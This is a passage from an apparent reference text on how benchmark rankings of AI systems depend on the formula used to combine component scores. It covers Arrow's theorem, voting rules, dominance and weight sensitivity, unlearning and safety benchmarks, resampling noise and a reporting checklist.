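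On HELM Safety, votes and averages rank the same six models in the same order, with GPT-5 first and Grok-4 last (calculated for this reference). This agreement is reassuring because the average depends largely on HarmBench, which has only one of the five votes.

Votes are much worse than averages at detecting indiscriminate refusal. A model that refuses everything except BBQ's multiple-choice questions would come fifth of seven by mean score, but second by mean win rate, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would win or tie for first on the three tests of harmful requests. Its XSTest score of 0.44 is less than half of any other model's, but would lower its win rate no more than a score of 0.94 would.

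### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule has some defect of this kind. Suppose there are at least three systems and at least two tests, and the rule uses only the order of the systems on each test. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works for every possible combination of test rankings.
- **Consistency.** It produces one complete ranking without cycles.
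- **Agreement.** If every test puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
- **No dictator.** No single test always decides the order, whatever the others show.
- **Independence.** The order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B, so adding or removing another system can't change it.

The Borda count violates independence, as the example of chatbot N showed. Ranking each pair of systems by which one wins more tests satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. The Condorcet–Kemeny rule, which the OECD manual applied to countries, resolves cycles but violates independence. Ranking by one test alone satisfies every condition except the ban on dictators.

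Arrow's theorem doesn't cover a plain average of raw scores, because an average uses the size of the scores as well as their order. K's mean stays above L's whatever happens to N. If every test ranks one model above another, the average does too, and it never produces a cycle. But averaging assumes that a point on one test is always worth a fixed number of points on another. The theorem therefore proves that designers who refuse to compare scores across tests have to give up something else, not that every overall ranking is arbitrary.

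Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with scores if each test's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because the scores can't then be compared across tests. Normalisation can also bring the problem back. With min-max scaling based on the best and worst chatbots in the table, K leads L by 0.90 to 0.73 before N joins and trails by 0.90 to 0.93 afterwards. N's score of 0.30 on harmful requests widens the range for that test, which shrinks L's normalised gap behind K. The Human Development Index avoids this by using fixed bounds.

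Zhang and Hardt add that in an average, a test whose scores vary much more than the others' can act almost like a dictator.

### Eight voting rules

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, offer eight rules and let users choose between them:

| Rule | Which system wins |
|---|---|
| Plurality | The one with the most first places |
| Borda | The one with the highest Borda count |
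| Dowdall | The one with the most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on |
| Threshold | The one with the fewest last places, with ties broken by the places just above last |
| Baldwin | The one left after repeatedly removing the lowest Borda count and recounting |
| Condorcet | The one that beats each rival on more tests than it loses, if there is one |
| Copeland | The one with the most rivals beaten, minus the rivals that beat it |
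| Minimax | The one whose heaviest defeat by any rival is smallest |

The Threshold rule penalises last place even if every system did well, and it treats a narrow last place the same as a disastrous one. It doesn't set a minimum score, so it is less suited to safety than its name suggests.

Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and seven on VALUE, which tests video understanding. They compared five of the rules with the arithmetic mean. On GLUE, all five kept the same leader. On SuperGLUE, Borda and Minimax kept it, but Plurality, Dowdall and Copeland each put a different system first.

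Human test-takers, whose results GLUE lists beside those of AI systems, rose by as many as 13 places. Plurality and Dowdall ranked humans second because humans came first on several tests. How far AI systems had overtaken people on GLUE therefore depended partly on the voting rule.

The paper also reports Kendall's tau between each rule's ranking and the mean's, but some of these figures can't be right. On SuperGLUE, Borda and the mean agree on the leader, the top three, the top five, the bottom five and the bottom seven. Tau must therefore be about 0.5 or higher (calculated for this reference), but the paper reports 0.24.

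To test independence, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already included. On GLUE this happened about eight times per run under Borda, nine under Dowdall, only about three under Copeland and Minimax, and never under the mean. But Minimax left 21 of the 30 systems tied. Plurality left 25 tied, and its order still changed about five times per run.

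They also suggest having tests of the same kind share one vote, so that a topic doesn't gain influence just because it has more tests. Three tests of harmful requests, for example, would each count for a third of a vote. This would address the imbalance in HELM Safety, though someone still has to decide which tests belong together.

### Diversity and stability

A benchmark with varied tests covers more of what people care about, but its ranking may be easier to overturn. Zhang and Hardt studied this trade-off in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates.

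They measure diversity by how much the tests' rankings disagree. For each system, add up its places on all n tests. Let Σ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With m systems,

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

If every test gives the same ranking, diversity is 0. If many tests rank the systems at random, it is close to 1.

Sensitivity is how far the ranking can move after changes that the researchers consider irrelevant. For win rates, they take the top fifth of the models and search for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of that top fifth if added. For averages, they replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order, so it affects the ranking just as lowering the test's weight would. The search can cut a test's weight by 99% or more.

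| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks that use averages, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and at 0.77 with the largest move. For those that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The researchers also added two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tests and one with random tests. If the figures include these two extremes, they probably raise the correlations.

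These are worst cases, and a 99% cut in a test's weight is hard to call irrelevant. Under a more realistic limit, where every test had to keep at least half its weight, one of the 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move about 45 places, although only 13% of pairs were reversed. For win rates, more than half of the benchmarks allowed some model to move at least half of the maximum distance. Half the maximum can be as little as two places, as on one HEIM benchmark for image generators, where the top fifth is only five models.

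With only six tests, random rankings would have an average diversity of 0.83 (calculated for this reference), so the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests agree about as little as random rankings would. This is probably partly because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of thousands of models. Among models with similar averages, those that do better on one test must do worse on others.

The rankings of Dorna and colleagues' eight unlearning methods on forgetting, privacy and utility have a diversity of 0.82. Three random rankings would average 0.67, so these rankings differ more than chance would predict (both figures were calculated for this reference). If the trade-off also holds for unlearning benchmarks, it would help explain why small changes in the formula moved GradDiff from last place to first.

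### Rankings that share a structure

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of test rankings might occur. Some combinations make majority voting go in a circle, with system A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. If real tests never produce those combinations, a simple majority of tests may be enough to rank the systems.

The best-known favourable pattern is called single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be arranged along one line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each test has one best system and its results get worse in both directions from there. The best system can differ between tests. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when rankings are single-peaked and the number of tests is odd, majority comparisons never form a cycle. In that case, majority comparisons also meet Arrow's remaining conditions.

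Among three systems, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one system is never last. Gordienko and colleagues give an example with three OpenAI models answering questions about ageing:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Newer GPT-4 | Older GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5 | Older GPT-4 | Newer GPT-4 |
| Short output | Older GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Newer GPT-4 |

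The older GPT-4 is never last, and it beats each of the others on two of the three measures. But on formal logic questions, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 are each last on one measure, and the majority comparisons form a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for this pattern in HELM's results on MMLU. They tested all 3,486 combinations of 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures. In 40.9% of the combinations, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The figure was 99.0% when all the measures were versions of accuracy, and 33.1% when they included speed or length of output.

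The pattern is therefore most common where it's least needed, among metrics such as four versions of accuracy that rarely disagree about anything important. The tests also used small sets of models, including 60 random sets of three to five. Three random rankings of three systems are single-peaked 78% of the time in a single subject (calculated for this reference), and the pattern is less likely in larger sets.

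A majority ranking can be consistent even when the rankings it combines are not single-peaked, though. With one accuracy measure, speed and length, only 39.8% of the rankings in individual subjects were single-peaked, but 80.8% produced no cycle. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments, only four had single-peaked rankings or one of the two other favourable patterns that Gordienko and colleagues studied. But 40 gave a consistent majority ranking, and on another 21, one system beat all the others despite a contradiction in the full ranking.

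### Forgetting, utility and privacy as voters

Gordienko and colleagues didn't test unlearning benchmarks, so whether forgetting, utility and privacy rankings have this structure is a matter of inference.

It seems plausible for versions of one method that differ only in strength. If they are ordered from gentlest to strongest, utility should be best at the gentle end, forgetting at the strong end, and privacy somewhere in between, where the model matches the retain model. The attack results in *LUME* are consistent with this, since they passed the ideal value as training continued.

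A majority vote would then be consistent, but the privacy vote would decide every comparison. The stronger version always wins on forgetting and the gentler one on utility, so those two votes cancel out. The ranking would therefore depend heavily on membership inference attacks, three of which were the least reliable metrics in Dorna and colleagues' tests.

Different methods are less likely to fit on one line, because they damage a model in different ways. In Dorna and colleagues' results, SimNPO, RMU and GradDiff are each last of the three on one component, so the rankings aren't single-peaked. Three of the eight methods even form a cycle (calculated for this reference):

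| Winner | Loser | Components won |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | IdkNLL | Forgetting (0.47 to 0.08), privacy (0.50 to 0.17) |
| IdkNLL | GradDiff | Privacy (0.17 to 0.003), utility (0.93 to 0.79) |
| GradDiff | RMU | Forgetting (0.97 to 0.47), utility (0.79 to 0.61) |

The cycle doesn't affect first place, since SimNPO beats every other method on both privacy and utility. SimNPO also leads the Borda count, where GradDiff ties with RMU for fifth.

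Scoring forgetting by its closeness to the retain model removes the cycle. IdkNLL then beats GradDiff on all three components, and the majority comparisons give a complete ranking: SimNPO, UNDIAL, RMU, NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO, IdkNLL, GradDiff. The diversity of the three rankings falls from 0.82 to 0.47 (calculated for this reference). Much of the disagreement between these components therefore came from rewarding methods for forgetting more than the retain model, and no voting rule can correct that if the method that overshoots the most ranks first on forgetting.

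## How to test whether a ranking depends on its formula

Averages, thresholds and votes can rank the same systems differently, but a reader with the component scores can work out how much a ranking depends on the choice of formula. For the eight unlearning methods in OpenUnlearning, only 3 of the 28 pairs would keep their order under every reasonable formula. Other benchmarks report tests of their own rankings, which barely changed.

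### Pairs that no formula can reverse

If system A dominates system B, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one, no formula that rewards improvement on every component can rank B above A. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that a weighted average ranks A at or above B under every set of weights only if A is at least as good on every component. If B is better on one component, putting all the weight on that component ranks B above A. Normalisation doesn't change these results as long as it preserves the order of the systems on each component.

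In OpenUnlearning's results for forgetting, privacy and utility, SimNPO dominates UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and AltPO dominates IdkDPO. The last case depends on rounding, because the two methods have the same printed scores for privacy and utility. Changing the weights in a weighted average could reverse the order of any of the other 25 pairs. All counts of dominance in this section were calculated for this reference.

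Scoring forgetting by closeness to the retain model raises the count from 3 to 14. SimNPO then dominates the other seven methods, so it ranks first under any formula that rewards improvement.

Dominance is a very strict test, though. None of the five teams ranked on SemEval's 7B model dominates another, yet AILS-NTUA wins under every mean tried earlier. Foster and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the weight can change before a comparison reverses. Let g be the leader's advantage under the original weights, and h the rival's largest advantage on any one component. If a share ε of the total weight moves to that component, the leader's advantage becomes (1 − ε)g − εh. It reaches zero when

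ε = g / (g + h)

AILS-NTUA leads ZJUKLAB by 0.218 on the plain average, and ZJUKLAB's largest advantage on any component is 0.117. This gives an ε of 0.65, meaning almost two thirds of the weight would have to move before ZJUKLAB took the lead. SimNPO leads GradDiff by 0.062 on the plain average, but GradDiff is 0.65 ahead on forgetting, so moving 9% of the weight is enough to reverse their order (both thresholds calculated for this reference).

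### Varying several choices at once

Weights are only one of the choices that can change a ranking. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed testing composite scores by varying the choices behind them. The OECD manual applies this approach to 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index:

1. List the options for each choice. The manual varies the normalisation, the combining rule, the method of setting weights and the expert who supplies them. It also drops one of the eight components in most runs.
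2. Pick one option for each choice at random, leaving out combinations that don't work. A geometric mean can't use standardised values, for example, because some are negative.
3. Rank the countries, and repeat the draw many times.
4. Report each country's median rank and the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.
5. Calculate how much of the variation comes from each choice.

The last step calculates the correlation ratio for each of the designers' choices. Paruolo and colleagues used the same measure for the effective importance of components. The manual also uses a total effect, which includes each choice's interactions with the others.

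On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The table shows what drove that average movement.

| Choice | Share of variation, alone | Share including combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Dropping a component | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Method of setting weights | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The first column adds up to only 0.50, so half of the variation comes from combinations of choices, which a designer who changed one choice at a time would miss. The Netherlands, for example, did well under a geometric mean with weights that experts set by dividing up a budget of points, and badly under the pairwise rule with weights from experts' comparisons of components.

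In a second analysis, the manual assumed that everyone had agreed on an arithmetic mean, and the ranks varied much less. It recommends agreeing on the combining rule first, because a robust index is unlikely otherwise.

This test can be run on a small scale with OpenUnlearning's eight methods. The table gives 12 rankings, one for each combination of mean (arithmetic, geometric or harmonic), privacy (included or left out) and forgetting score (as published or by closeness to the retain model). The ranks were calculated for this reference from rounded scores, so the middle places are approximate.

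| Method | Best rank | Median rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| UNDIAL | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| NPO | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| RMU | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| AltPO | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| IdkDPO | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| IdkNLL | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| GradDiff | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The choice of mean never changes first place here. GradDiff comes first under all three means when privacy is left out and forgetting has no upper target, and SimNPO comes first in the other nine rankings. Normalisation had almost no effect in the Technology Achievement Index because all three normalisation methods kept the countries in the same order on each component. But scoring methods by closeness to the retain model matters because it reverses the order of those that overshoot.

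These ranges also depend on which options the analyst includes, and one absurd formula can make any ranking look fragile. Seth and McGillivray assume that people have already agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component. If each of three components must have between 25% and 50% of the weight, AILS-NTUA stays first among SemEval's five ranked teams under every permitted weighted average, but GradDiff can still overtake SimNPO (calculated for this reference).

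### Benchmarks that tested their own rankings

*FinTrace* ranks 13 models by the plain average of nine metrics. It also dropped each metric in turn and ranked the models again. Five of the nine new rankings matched the published one, and the other four each swapped one pair of models, for a Kendall's tau of 0.974. Replacing the average with the median also swapped one pair. A harmonic mean, calculated for this reference, swaps one pair too, putting Qwen3.5-397B ahead of Kimi-2.5 in fifth place.

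Changing the judge affected the ranking slightly more than changing the formula did. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge of six metrics, two pairs of models swapped places and tau fell to 0.949. One of the swaps put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in second place.

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether models commit to a view when asked for their own opinion and report neutrally when asked what experts think. They gave eight models 104 questions in five phrasings each. Their score is

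score = (0.20a + 0.50s + 0.30p) × (1 + 0.25c)

Here a is the increase in first-person phrases such as "I think" when the prompt asks for the model's own view, and s is the increase in the share of sentences that take a position. Of the other two components, p measures how much the meaning of the answer changes between a neutral prompt and one about experts, and c measures how consistent the model's position is across phrasings.

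The paper reports a tau of at least 0.79 between the published ranking and every alternative that combines the main components, but that figure comes from ranking by s alone. The alternatives that do combine components, including equal weights and a version without c, all reach at least 0.857, so the ranking is stable across them. Ranking by p alone would order the models very differently, with a tau of only 0.21.

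The order of the top three is less secure. DeepSeek-V3.2 leads under the published formula, but Gemma-3-27B leads on s alone. Liu and Ren therefore decline to name a winner, but they defend which models make the top four and the order of the bottom two.

### Why some rankings hold

Formulas tend to agree when components rise together. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the number of robust comparisons to Kendall's tau and to the statistical association between components. With two components and no ties, the link is simple because one system in a pair dominates the other exactly when both components rank them in the same order.

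In Liu and Ren's results, the components a and s rank 26 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order. In OpenUnlearning, forgetting and privacy rank only 5 of 28 pairs in the same order and 20 in opposite orders, and the other three pairs are tied on privacy (calculated for this reference).

The next table extends the comparison to other benchmarks. If the components were unrelated, one system would dominate the other in about one pair in 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of components. The last column gives the smallest share of the weight that would have to move from an equal weighting for the leader to lose first place. All figures were calculated for this reference, and the row for Liu and Ren leaves out the consistency component, c.

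| Benchmark | Components | Pairs with dominance | Expected if unrelated | Weight that must move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | 3 | 3 of 28 | 7 | 9% |
| Open-MMUnlearning | 3 | 4 of 45 | 11 | 0% (tie) |
| SemEval, 7B model | 3 | 0 of 10 | 2.5 | 65% |
| Liu and Ren | 3 | 15 of 28 | 7 | 51% |
| HELM Safety, six models | 5 | 5 of 15 | 0.9 | 38% |
| *FinTrace* | 9 | 25 of 78 | 0.3 | 42% |

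All three unlearning benchmarks have fewer dominant pairs than unrelated components would produce, and the other three benchmarks have more. Competing components don't always make first place sensitive to the formula, though. In SemEval, AILS-NTUA stayed first because it was the only ranked team with a good privacy score and its rivals' advantages on the other two components were small.

Even *FinTrace*'s metrics conflict somewhat. Two of the nine measure efficiency, by checking whether a model takes no more steps than a reference solution and whether it avoids repeating itself. Qwen-3.5-9B scores perfectly on both because it hardly used its tools, and it comes last on the other seven. Similarly, a model too damaged to function can get a perfect score for forgetting. Without the two efficiency metrics, the number of model pairs in which one model dominates the other would rise from 25 to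 56 of 78.

The ranking holds because these two metrics together have only two ninths of the weight, and one of them hardly varies among most models. If the step metric had half the weight, OSS-120B would rise from 11th to 4th, Gemini 3 Flash would fall from 8th to last, and tau would drop to 0.44 (calculated for this reference). Dropping one metric at a time can't reveal this, because it never gives a competing metric much more weight. Designers should also try increasing the weight of each component, especially any that a useless system could score well on.

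### Noise is a separate problem

A ranking can stay the same under every formula and still depend on luck. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems, reports a single percentage for each system, so it needs no formula to combine scores. But Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found in *SOTA or Luck?* that its 500 tasks are too few to separate the top 13 of the 173 systems.

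One study drew 5,000 random samples of the tasks and ranked the systems again on each sample. For each system, it recorded a range containing at least 80% of that system's ranks. It then worked down the leaderboard, adding systems to the leading tier as long as all the ranges in the tier shared at least one rank. The two systems tied for first, with 79.2%, ranked first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-placed system ranked first in 26.4%. The leading tier contained more than one system on 12 of the 14 benchmarks examined.

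The size of a tier also depends on choices that widen or narrow the ranges. With ranges covering 95% of the ranks instead of 80%, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 systems to 24. Each sample contained only about 270 tasks, which suits the method's correction for lucky winners but makes the ranges wider than samples of 500 would. Systems that share a tier may still differ in ability, but the test can't separate them reliably.

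Picking the highest score also tends to pick a lucky one. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than that. Halving the effect of luck takes about four times as many tasks.

Testing on more tasks would reduce noise, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about the formula. GradDiff leads SimNPO on forgetting by 0.65, which is far too much to be noise, and their order would still depend on whether the formula includes privacy. The stability that the NeurIPS organisers reported is also only stability against noise, not against a change of formula.

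Resampling tasks also misses some kinds of noise. Xu and colleagues reused existing answers and judgments, and Liu and Ren asked each question once in each phrasing, so neither study measures how much a model's score would change if it answered the same questions again.

### A reporting checklist

The following steps need little more than a spreadsheet once the component scores and the results for each task are available:

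1. **Publish every component for every system**, with enough decimals to recompute the ranking. In OpenUnlearning, three methods have the same rounded privacy score, which hides their order on that component.
2. **Include systems whose place is obvious**, such as the original model, the retain model, a ruined model or a chatbot that refuses everything. If one of them lands in the wrong place, change the score before ranking anything else.
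3. **Give each component the right target.** If a system can overshoot, score its distance from the target.
4. **State the trade-off rates in plain units**, such as how many refused harmless requests cost as much as one answered harmful request. Agree on a permitted range of weights before seeing the results.
5. **List the systems that no other system dominates**, and count the pairs in which one system dominates the other.
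6. **Vary the formula, the weights and the set of components together.** Report each system's best, median and worst rank, and say which choice moves it most.
7. **Resample the tasks and report tiers.** Where a language model judges the answers, repeat the ranking with another judge.
8. **Say which score selected each system's settings**, especially if it differs from the final score.
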